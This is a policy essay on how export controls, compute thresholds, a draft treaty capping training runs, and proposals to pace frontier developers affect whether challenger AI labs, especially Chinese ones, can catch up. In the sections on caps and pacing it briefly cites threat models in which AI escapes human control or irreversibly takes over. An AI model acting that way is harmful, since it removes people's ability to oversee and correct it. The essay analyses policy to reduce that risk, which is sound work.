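### Large groups and small labs

Access to chips varies widely among Chinese companies. According to Hindustan Times, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and they get priority for the best Chinese ones. Even so, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the restrictions would slow the training of its Hunyuan models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head.

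Moonshot has no such reserves. It rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas access. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then come out around the middle of 2027, according to The Business Times. Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July, so on its usual schedule K4 would come out around January 2027. A six-month delay is longer than any of the capability delays in the table above, which makes sense for a company that rents a far larger share of its computing power than average.

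Moonshot is looking for more computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. The rule also covers European data centres, so large rentals there would need the same licences. Other Chinese companies are exploring local entities with no obvious connection to China, but industry insiders told Hindustan Times that this is risky and that clusters large enough to train new models will be hard to find.

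A delay is also more dangerous for a small lab. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are not profitable and need to keep releasing new models to raise money. Ivan Su, an analyst at the financial firm Morningstar, told Hindustan Times that stalling is "an existential risk" for companies without other income. Tencent can release a model six months late and still earn money from its games and WeChat. The exemption for recommender systems also helps large groups, because they are the ones that run shops and video platforms.

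The rule may therefore affect which Chinese companies are close to the frontier more than how far behind China is. If Moonshot fails and its researchers move to Alibaba, China loses one AI developer but keeps much of the expertise. Some researchers might leave the country instead, as one investor in Shanghai fears.

### Chinese chips

Critics argue that the controls speed up the development of Chinese chips by giving domestic manufacturers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to sell China more chips so that Chinese developers keep using American technology. Those sales would also benefit Nvidia.

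Chinese chipmakers are gaining customers. Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about twice its share in 2023. The bank UBS thinks domestic companies could increase their share of China's AI processor supply from 40 per cent in 2025 to nearly 90 per cent in 2028. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that they will reach a similar share of the high-end market as early as 2026. Their technology is improving too. Huawei will release the Ascend 960DT, a training chip, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips.

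But a large share of the Chinese market can still mean a small supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has started to make a generation of this memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. If Huawei could use only Chinese memory, its output might stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

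CFR made what it considers a very optimistic assumption, that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's computing power would fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

It is also hard to tell how much of the Chinese effort is a response to the controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) points out that China launched its main programmes for the chip industry years before the first restrictions. China's own decision to block the H200 also pushed customers towards Huawei. The rule on rented chips probably adds to demand for Chinese chips, since a company that can't rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has to look for chips in China. Global Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper, quotes analysts who expect a faster switch to domestic chips, mainly for running existing models.

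More demand can't raise supply much while Chinese factories lack the best lithography machines and enough memory, both of which the controls restrict. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, although Huawei's chips would still be three to four years behind Nvidia's. The critics' argument is therefore weak for the next two or three years and stronger for the 2030s. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

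### DeepSeek as evidence against the controls

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Data from Epoch AI seems to support that conclusion, since Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14.

DeepSeek's success is weak evidence about the effects of a complete ban, because DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Other labs kept up partly by renting chips, which the controls didn't effectively cover until November 2026. DeepSeek trained efficiently, but with more chips it could have trained a larger model.

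A better test compares Chinese labs with where they would have been without the controls. Nobody can observe that, but the Institute for Progress estimated how far behind they should be based on computing power alone. It puts US compute at about 16 times China's and calculates a lag of 13 months, twice the six and a half months it observed. The simple lag formula gives about the same result (ln 16 / ln 14 = 1.05 years, or just under 13 months). The institute attributes the shorter observed lag to distillation, which it considers as valuable as having four times as many chips. Others give more credit to Chinese engineering.

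ServerNews describes the 16-fold figure as a lead in computing power for training. It can hardly be a ratio of all AI chips, because sixteen times China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents would be about 74 million. The world had at most about 17 million at the end of 2025, and even if that number has tripled since, it is still well below 74 million.

Export controls also can't be the only reason for the gap. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they could not have matched American spending even without the controls. This applies less to ByteDance and Alibaba, which could draw on revenue from their other businesses and tried to buy more than a million H200s.

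*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, objects to comparing national totals. It argues that China only needs to concentrate enough chips in one lab, and already has enough to match leading American training runs of around 100,000 chips. By ChinaTalk's numbers, that would take about 3 per cent of China's frontier compute. But competing companies own the chips, so the government would have to take them from some of China's most successful businesses. A lab also needs many more chips for experiments than for the final run, and the largest American runs are still growing.

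Serving customers is harder to concentrate in this way. In 2025, Chinese labs were already having more trouble running their models than training them, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Moonshot admitted that Kimi K2 was extremely slow in the days after its launch.

Anthropic, which competes with these labs, thinks that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. With effective compute growing 14-fold a year, an 11-fold advantage amounts to a lead of about 11 months, and a 24-month lead would require an advantage of almost 200-fold. Anthropic's higher figure therefore also depends on its expectation that leading models will speed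 up AI research, turning a lead in computing power into a growing lead in methods as well.

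## Thresholds and caps on the size of training runs

Export controls hold back developers in particular countries, while thresholds and caps also apply to the leaders' training runs. A threshold attaches legal duties to large runs without limiting their size, so the leader can keep scaling up, and the main effect on a challenger is added cost. A cap forbids runs above a set size, so the leader's runs can't grow past it and the challenger has a fixed target.

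The European Union and three American states have thresholds. No government has adopted a cap, so the effect of a cap on challengers is still theoretical.

### What the thresholds require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer then has to assess and reduce that risk. Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a developer can escape this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and that the European Commission can change the threshold as hardware and methods improve. A challenger a year behind the leader can therefore argue that its model is less capable, but it loses that argument as it catches up.

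The EU's AI Office has had full powers to investigate developers and enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect a week earlier, postponed the rules for AI in areas such as hiring and credit but, according to National Law Review, left the duties for the largest models on schedule. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

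California's law, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. The count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages. The law also separates developers by revenue, as its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows:

| Duty | Developer above 10^26 FLOP | Same, with revenue above $500 million |
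|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Regularly send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |

A start-up with no customers could train the largest model in the world and still have only the lighter duties. But the revenue of affiliated companies also counts, so a start-up controlled by a large technology group would have the full set of duties.

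New York now uses the same two thresholds and exempts universities doing academic research, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026 that also requires yearly independent audits of large developers (KPMG, 2026). Congress has not overridden any of these laws. The proposed FRONTIER Act would limit what states can require of AI developers, but one of its two sponsors now wants to let stronger state rules stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

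### What compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost 0.07 to 1.34 per cent of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. The organisation was arguing for stricter rules, and it based its estimate on a demanding draft from the European Parliament, not the final Act. The American Enterprise Institute argues that official estimates of such costs may be much too low, but its evidence is weak because it asked language models how many hours compliance would take.

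Much of the compliance work is the same for a small model as for a large one, so its cost matters more as a share of development cost than as a total. Suppose that compliance takes 20 specialists who cost $500,000 a year each, or $10 million in total. The table below compares that with the cost of developing a model when compute rents for $4.50 per H100-hour. The final training run takes 23 per cent of research compute in the first three rows, as at MiniMax, and 10 per cent in the last, as at OpenAI. Staff and other expenses add another 50 per cent to the cost of compute.

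| Final run | Cost of the final run | Whole development budget | Compliance as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $4.2 million | $27 million | 36% |
| 10^25 FLOP | $42 million | $270 million | 3.6% |
| 10^26 FLOP | $420 million | $2.7 billion | 0.4% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (the frontier) | $2.1 billion | $32 billion | 0.03% |

The $10 million figure is deliberately high. If The Future Society's top figure of 1.34 per cent applies to the smallest runs, compliance for a $27 million project would cost about $370,000. Even at $10 million, the cost is trivial at California's threshold and bearable at the EU's. It would become a serious obstacle only if lawmakers applied the same duties to much smaller runs.

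### Who crosses a line that stays still

A fixed threshold covers more developers every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models, such as record-setting or widely used ones, would pass 10^26 FLOP if past trends continued. The median projection rises from 10 models at the start of 2026 to about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 in 2028 and 235 in 2030. The 2030 projection ranges from 61, if investment levels off, to 528, if it booms and spreads to more developers. These figures count each new base model once, so a regulator that also counted the versions developers make from it would have far more to review.

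On this projection, 10^26 FLOP will be an average amount of compute for a notable model by 2030. The extra models will come mostly from companies behind the frontier. If the largest run today is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a challenger with a tenth of that is over the EU's threshold but under California's. If its runs grow fivefold a year, it will cross California's threshold in about five months, and a challenger with a hundredth of the leader's compute will cross it in about 22 months. Moonshot probably used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train Kimi K3, so at the same growth rate it would cross California's threshold in a year.

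A threshold that rose with the frontier would spare most of these companies. California's threshold is now about a fifth of the compute used in the largest training run. If it stayed at a fifth, a challenger with a tenth of the leader's compute would not reach it until it had cut the leader's advantage from tenfold to fivefold. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run.

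But a rising threshold also exempts increasingly capable models. If methods improve 2.8-fold a year, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take less than 5 × 10^24 in three years, which is below even the EU's present threshold. A developer can also distil a strong model into one that needs only a small training run. Maldonado notes that New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the legislature removed that provision in March 2026.

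California's legislature wrote both concerns into SB 53. It wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but warned that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement the law, lists which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

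### Whether thresholds keep newcomers out

In 2024 California considered a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train if people used those models to cause harm. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, said the bill would create legal fees without making AI safer, because the makers of a general-purpose technology couldn't know what the law required of them. He warned that it could stifle a young industry, according to Myrow's *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI models*. The governor vetoed the bill.

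Ng's objection is much weaker against SB 53, which lets large developers write their own safety plans and then requires them to follow those plans. Legislators also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The lower figure is about 0.2 per cent of the rent for a 10^26 FLOP run. Any newcomer that can afford to train a model of that size can also afford to comply.

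In the law's first year, SpaceXAI got back to within a few months of the frontier. Its Grok 3 had been the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP. This is some evidence that the law doesn't stop a challenger, but a company owned by SpaceX is not the sort of newcomer that critics have in mind. A start-up that gave up its plans because of the law would not appear in the data.

The heavier duties in SB 53 fall on companies with large revenues, including Anthropic, so Anthropic's support for it is not clear evidence that established companies welcome rules that burden their rivals. Pre-release testing may even shorten the gap between the leader's release and a challenger's, since it can delay the leader's launch while a challenger below the threshold releases its model at once.

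The risk to newcomers will increase if the threshold stays fixed while the duties grow. With hardware improving 1.4-fold a year, a 10^26 FLOP run that costs $420 million today would cost about $150 million in three years, which many more companies could afford. Illinois already requires audits, and in November 2026 California's government recommended further laws on safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

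### A draft treaty with a cap

Proposals for caps come mainly from people who fear that AI far more capable than humans could escape human control. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the treaties that restrict nuclear and chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers human extinction a likely result of the current AI race. The agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the most powerful AI from advancing, possibly for decades.

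The draft sets three limits on training:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, all new training runs are illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must show inspectors its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors.
- Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement must stay below 10^23 FLOP.

The coalition could also allow larger runs for specific purposes that it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

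The draft bans any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, to prevent secret training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the ban would affect few private individuals. Used efficiently, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Owners of larger clusters would have 120 days to declare them or move them to a monitored site. They could keep the chips and use them for permitted work, including running old models.

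The largest recent runs used about 500 times as much compute as the cap allows, and DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, used more than three times as much. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit partly to leave a safety margin in case methods improve. They counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released the weights of many of these, so no authority could prevent people from using them. The draft therefore leaves existing models in use and is meant only to stop anyone from improving them much.

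### How long a challenger takes to reach a cap

Suppose that a cap freezes the leader's training runs at their present size and that a challenger's runs are a tenth as large. If the challenger's runs grow by a factor of g each year, it reaches the cap after:

time = ln 10 / ln g years

A challenger whose computing power grows fivefold a year needs about 17 months to increase it tenfold. At twofold growth, which is close to what the Institute for Progress expected for China before the rule on rented chips, it needs 3.3 years. If the challenger never raises its spending and gains only from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year, it needs 6.8 years.

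Without the cap, a challenger growing fivefold a year would still reach the leader's present run size in 17 months, but by then the leader's runs would be ten times larger than they are now. The cap makes catching up possible by stopping the leader's runs from growing.

The cap would not reduce the challenger's lag at first. Suppose that methods improve 2.8-fold a year for everyone, so that the challenger's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, and that the challenger is about 10 months behind when the cap takes effect. For the next 10 months, it is still matching models that the leader built before the cap, so its lag doesn't change. It then starts matching models that the leader improved through better methods alone, and the lag falls to zero over the following seven months. A government that judged the policy after six months would wrongly conclude that it had no effect on competition.

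### How the level of the cap changes the result

A looser cap lets the leader keep growing for a time. If the limit is ten times today's largest run and both companies' runs grow fivefold a year, the leader needs 17 months to reach it and the challenger needs almost three years. A tighter cap may put both companies at the limit immediately.

However, whether old models stay in use matters more as the cap gets tighter. If a leader trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP before a cap of 10^24 took effect, nobody may use that much compute on a new model. A new model can match the old one only when better methods have made up for the 500-fold difference in compute. The table gives both waiting times for a leader at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a challenger at 5 × 10^25. The last two columns assume that the new run is already at the cap, so they count only gains from better methods.

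| Cap | Challenger reaches the cap, growing 5-fold a year | Challenger reaches the cap, growing 2-fold a year | New model matches the best old one, methods improving 2.8-fold a year | Same, methods improving 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.9 years | 6.6 years | No wait | No wait |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 17 months | 3.3 years | No wait | No wait |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5 months | 1 year | 19 months | 8 months |
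| 10^25 FLOP | At once | At once | 3.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | At once | At once | 6 years | 2.7 years |

Renting the computing power for a run at the 10^24 cap would cost only about $4 million, so almost any serious start-up could afford one. But customers would prefer the leader's old model for years. The draft agreement also restricts research on better methods, and if those restrictions worked completely, a new developer's model might never match the leader's old one.

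Banning old models as well would remove the leaders' advantage, but unevenly. Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5.2, but Moonshot can't recall Kimi K3.1 Pro from everyone who has downloaded it. Companies with closed models would therefore lose the most, and people willing to break the law and keep using their copies would have the best models.

If models that predate the agreement remain legal, open weights are a newcomer's best way to compete. A newcomer could take the strongest open-weight model and train it further with up to 10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $420,000. Anthropic could do the same with its own stronger model. The gap between the best open and closed models on the day of the agreement would then last, unless the further training helped one side more than the other.

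### Chips and secret methods

A company that reaches the cap has matched the size of the leader's final training run, but not necessarily its other uses of compute. A leader with ten times as many chips could still run ten times as many experiments, generate more training data, serve more customers and use more compute on each answer. Challengers could therefore do equally large training runs and still have worse products.

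A limit on total chips could remove this advantage or make it permanent. If every company had the same ceiling, a challenger could eventually match the leader in running experiments and serving users as well as in training. If each company were capped at the number of chips it already owned, a challenger with a tenth of the leader's chips would need almost three years for a training run that took the leader 100 days.

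Secret methods would matter more under a cap than they do now, because nobody could make up for inferior methods with a larger run. Suppose both companies train at the limit, but the leader's methods are twice as efficient. As long as the leader keeps that advantage, the challenger stays about eight months behind if methods improve 2.8-fold a year, and under four months behind if they improve 10-fold a year. If both use the same published methods, equal runs should produce roughly equal models.

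The draft agreement's list of approved methods could weaken secrecy. A developer would need the coalition's approval before using a new technique in a run above 10^22 FLOP. If the list were public, every challenger could see which techniques work. But the draft doesn't require the list to be published, and it requires inspectors to protect trade secrets in the data they see.

### Whether methods would keep improving

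A cap on training slows the leader less if researchers can still find better methods with small experiments. Peter Barnett, who also helped write the draft agreement, tried to measure this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, he estimated the total operations in its inventors' published experiments and the speed of the hardware they used.

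He then asked how many of these experiments a cap would have allowed. About half would have fitted within the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half could have run on eight or fewer H100s. The experiments behind the Transformer took only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight older chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any operations, because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and could be tested without a full training run. Some of those nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, which divides a model's training among many chips, used about as much computing power as 50 H100s.

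Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He draws the same conclusion about American export controls, since rival countries already have enough chips for research on algorithms.

His figures leave out failed experiments, which inventors seldom publish, and much of the later testing of whether a method still helps in a large model. They also exclude post-training and everything closed developers have kept secret. However, researchers under a cap would probably use their compute more carefully than the inventors in his sample did.

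The experiments are also getting larger. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued until 2028, the typical innovation would need 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft agreement bans training altogether. A cap might then slow research more than the historical record suggests.

Barnett's count also doesn't weight innovations by how much they helped, so half of the innovations doesn't mean half of the progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues calculated that most of the gain from better methods since 2012 came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the Transformer and a better division of compute between model size and data.

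The two studies can both be right, because inventing a method and benefiting from it require different amounts of compute. The Transformer took little compute to invent, but most of its value appeared in training runs much larger than the original ones. A cap would let a small team find the next such idea but prevent everyone from using it at full scale. Researchers might also miss the idea under a cap if, like multi-query attention, it shows little benefit in a small model.

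A cap on training runs mostly helps challengers. The leader can't use very large runs to discover or exploit methods that work only at that scale, and a laboratory with a few dozen chips can make many smaller discoveries. Those discoveries are a problem for people who want a cap for safety, because they let capabilities keep improving below the limit. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To hold capabilities constant, the limit would have to fall just as fast, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues consider that unacceptable, so the agreement they propose also restricts research.

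### What happens when a cap ends

Opponents of caps argue that slowing AI now could make it advance dangerously fast later. While a cap is in force, companies may keep buying chips to serve customers, and researchers may keep improving methods. If the cap suddenly ends, the leading developers can combine these chips and methods in one enormous training run. The term for this stored-up potential is an "overhang."

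The jump in the size of training runs after the cap ends could be large but still not restore all the lost growth. Without a cap, training runs growing fivefold a year would become 125 times larger over three years. If the leader's stock of chips grew only 2.5-fold a year under the cap, it would have about 16 times as many chips after three years. It could then immediately try a run 16 times larger, but would need more time and chips to return to the old trend.

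An overhang could also undo a challenger's progress. Suppose a challenger has reached the cap but the leader still owns ten times as many chips. When the cap ends, the leader can immediately start a run ten times larger, and a few months later the challenger is about as far behind as it was before the cap. An equal limit on each company's total chips would prevent this, because neither company would have a larger stockpile.

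Defenders of caps reply that a leader couldn't immediately use all its chips well. Developers learn from each generation of models how to build the next, so a run of 10^28 FLOP will probably go better for a team that has already completed one of 10^27. Stronger models also bring in revenue and help with research, and a cap delays both. Companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for larger training runs. There is no close historical parallel, so nobody knows how much of the lost progress a company could recover.

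Some critics argue instead that a cap would create an overhang in methods. They say labs that can buy more compute every year have little reason to look for radically more efficient methods, and that a cap would leave them no other way to progress. If some of the new methods also suited large models, AI could end up more capable after the cap than it would have been without one. Barnett accepts that scarcity might push research in this direction, but he expects it to favour methods that suit small models. Sceptics ask why labs that already spend billions on research would neglect such large gains. The overhang argument is plausible but has little direct evidence.

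An overhang matters only if the cap ends suddenly or someone evades it. Scher and colleagues would keep their cap until researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in controlling AI and the world had a monitored joint project to continue development. Lifting the cap this way would avoid an unrestricted race, but they admit that the agreement might collapse before then.

A cap that rises a little each year is less vulnerable to a sudden end, but a challenger takes longer to reach it. If the cap doubled every year, a challenger that started with a tenth of the leader's run size and grew fivefold a year would catch up after ln 10 / ln 2.5, or about two and a half years, compared with 17 months under a fixed cap. A challenger that only doubled its run size each year would never catch up, because the cap would rise just as fast.

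## Proposals to slow the leading companies

Many people at the leading companies want a milder measure than a cap. They want to slow the development of the most capable models without ending it, which they call pacing. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help build the international tools for pacing, according to a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP). Anthropic's chief executive joined them in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping rejected it, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

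Slowing the leading companies would make them easier to catch. But challengers that rely on those companies' outputs and methods would have less to copy, and some of the proposed rules would slow the challengers too.

### Four ways to slow a developer

One of the most detailed plans is AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which a group of AI forecasters published in August 2026. It suggests four kinds of rule for American companies:

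- A temporary pause, in which companies have to use all their compute to serve outside customers and have none left for training.
- Minimum shares of compute, for example 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. That leaves 5 per cent for building better models.
- An age limit on the models that companies use for AI research, so that they can use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
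- A limit on risk, for example a 1 per cent chance per month that a company causes an existential catastrophe. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would make the estimates.

The publication requirement gives companies little reason to disguise capability research as safety research. Regulators would find it very hard to tell the two apart, because many projects do both. But a company that has to publish its code and results pays for the research alone and shares the benefits with every competitor. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5 per cent and raise it if the research proved useful.

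The group modelled the minimum shares from the point when AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. It assumed that the published safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute would. The minimums slow progress, but most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak. The age limit allows faster progress at first than the minimums do, but slows it more later, when the group thinks extra time is more valuable.

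The risk limit could in principle put the delay where it is most needed. In the AI Futures Project's example, going from automated coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything takes 1.5 years at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Regulation reduces that chance to about 40 per cent, or roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three companies. The numbers are illustrative, and the group admits that the limit is enormously high by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules, for example, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

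### Which companies the rule covers

The minimum shares would apply to "frontier AI companies", and a challenger's prospects depend heavily on whether it counts as one. A leader that spends half its compute on research, as OpenAI did in 2025, would use 50 units out of 100 to improve its models. A challenger with 10 units that spends 80 per cent of them on research would use 8. With effective compute growing 14-fold a year, the challenger would be about eight months behind by the simple lag formula.

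Under the 70 and 25 per cent minimums, a covered company has 5 per cent of its compute left for capabilities, and its safety research adds as much to capabilities as another 5 per cent would. The table shows where the lag would settle. In the last column, both companies benefit equally from everything either one publishes.

| Companies covered | Leader's capability compute | Challenger's capability compute | Lag | Lag if published research helps both |
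|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 8 | 8 months | 8 months |
| Leader only | 10 | 8 | 1 month | None: the challenger moves ahead |
| Both | 10 | 1 | 10 months | 2 to 3 months |

A rule that covers only the leader nearly eliminates the gap, while one that covers both companies makes it slightly longer, because the challenger was putting a larger share of its compute into research and so loses more. The last column probably overstates the benefit of publication, since a company needs chips to turn a published method into a better model. Still, the leader in this example publishes ten times as much safety research as the challenger, so the challenger gains more from the exchange.

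A challenger without many customers would also struggle to meet the requirement that at least 70 per cent of its compute serve customers. It might have to leave chips idle or give its service away. The leader would raise its own share from 50 to 70 per cent, and the extra supply could push down the prices challengers charge.

Exempting small companies would avoid this but create a different problem. A company just below the size limit could put 80 per cent of its compute into better models. Just above the limit, it could put in only the equivalent of 10 per cent, and it would have to become eight times as large to regain the amount it had before. Many companies would stay just below the limit, or split up to get below it. Raising the minimum shares gradually as companies grow would remove most of that incentive.

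The other two long-term options also treat followers differently. Under the age limit, the public could probably use a new model before its developer's own researchers could use it for AI research. An exempt challenger could therefore rent the leader's newest model for its own research while the leader was still waiting. A risk limit would hardly restrict a company with weak models, and would tighten as the company approached the frontier. But it depends on the assessors' judgement, and the AI Futures Project warns that a government could use the limit to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share of compute is harder to abuse that way.

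American law would cover SpaceXAI and Meta more easily than the Chinese developers Moonshot and Zhipu. A rule that applied only in the United States could therefore slow American challengers along with the leaders and help only foreign challengers.

### A slower leader leaves less to copy

Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can sometimes go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the cycling term "drafting" because distillation is only one of the advantages of following. For example, leading companies pay a premium for new reinforcement-learning environments (sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring), which the sellers offer to others months later at a much lower price. If a follower pays a tenth of the original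 price, it can spend the savings on something else.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the present lag is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a slowdown. What matters is how much of China's progress would continue if American companies had less to offer. ChinaTalk puts Chinese models six to seven months behind at present, and 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. The AI Futures Project estimates a lead of four to eight months, but thinks that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely.

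These estimates can be turned into a rough formula. Let s be the share of the challenger's progress that comes from copying the leader, and let f be the leader's speed after the slowdown as a fraction of its old speed. If copying slows down in step with the leader, the challenger's own speed falls to (1 − s) + sf, and the time it needs to close the gap is:

time = present lag / ((1 − s) × (1 − f))

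For a challenger that is seven months behind, this gives:

| Leader's new speed | No copying | Half of progress from copying | Three quarters from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the old speed | 2.3 years | 4.7 years | 9.3 years |
| 50% | 14 months | 2.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 25% | 9 months | 19 months | 3.1 years |
| Complete halt | 7 months | 14 months | 2.3 years |

The middle column fits the published estimates best. If China is four to eight months behind and would need a year to catch up after the leading companies halt, copying provides between one third and two thirds of its progress.

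The formula understates the challenger's progress at first, because a company that is seven months behind can still learn from seven months of the leader's existing work before it runs out of things to copy. It also leaves out the possibility that the challenger's own research speeds up once it can no longer rely on the leader's. Even so, a moderate slowdown of the leader seems unlikely to let a challenger overtake it quickly if the challenger depends on the leader for half its progress.

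A compute advantage would also protect the leader. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can pace frontier development without losing its lead because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. IFP calculated a larger, 16-fold advantage for training. Parrack considers that the argument could fail if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, if export controls stopped working, or if the United States lost its lead by accident.

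If American companies develop very strong models before they can protect them, foreign spies may steal the weights and erase the lead at once. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that slowing capabilities development while rapidly improving security could leave the United States further ahead in the end. This is plausible, but it would work only if the companies used the extra time to improve security.

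American politicians would also have to decide how much of the lead they are willing to give up. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before the US slowed down, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. In that case, challengers would face ever tighter restrictions on chips and distillation while the leaders never slowed down.

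### AI that does AI research

The calculations so far assume that leaders and followers improve their methods at similar rates. That could stop being true if AI systems take over most of the research.

Suppose a challenger is six months behind when the leader's newest model doubles the speed of the leader's research. Over the next six months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. The challenger makes six months' worth at the old pace and then gets a similar model. It is still six months behind, but the leader now makes twice as much progress in that time, so the difference in capability has doubled.

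The lag grows if the challenger can't use its new model as intensively as the leader uses its own. A small company can compete for a few brilliant human researchers, but the number of AI researchers it can run depends on its chips. Parrack therefore expects a compute advantage to turn increasingly into an advantage in speed and manpower. A leader could also keep its best research model private, so nobody else could rent it or learn from its outputs.

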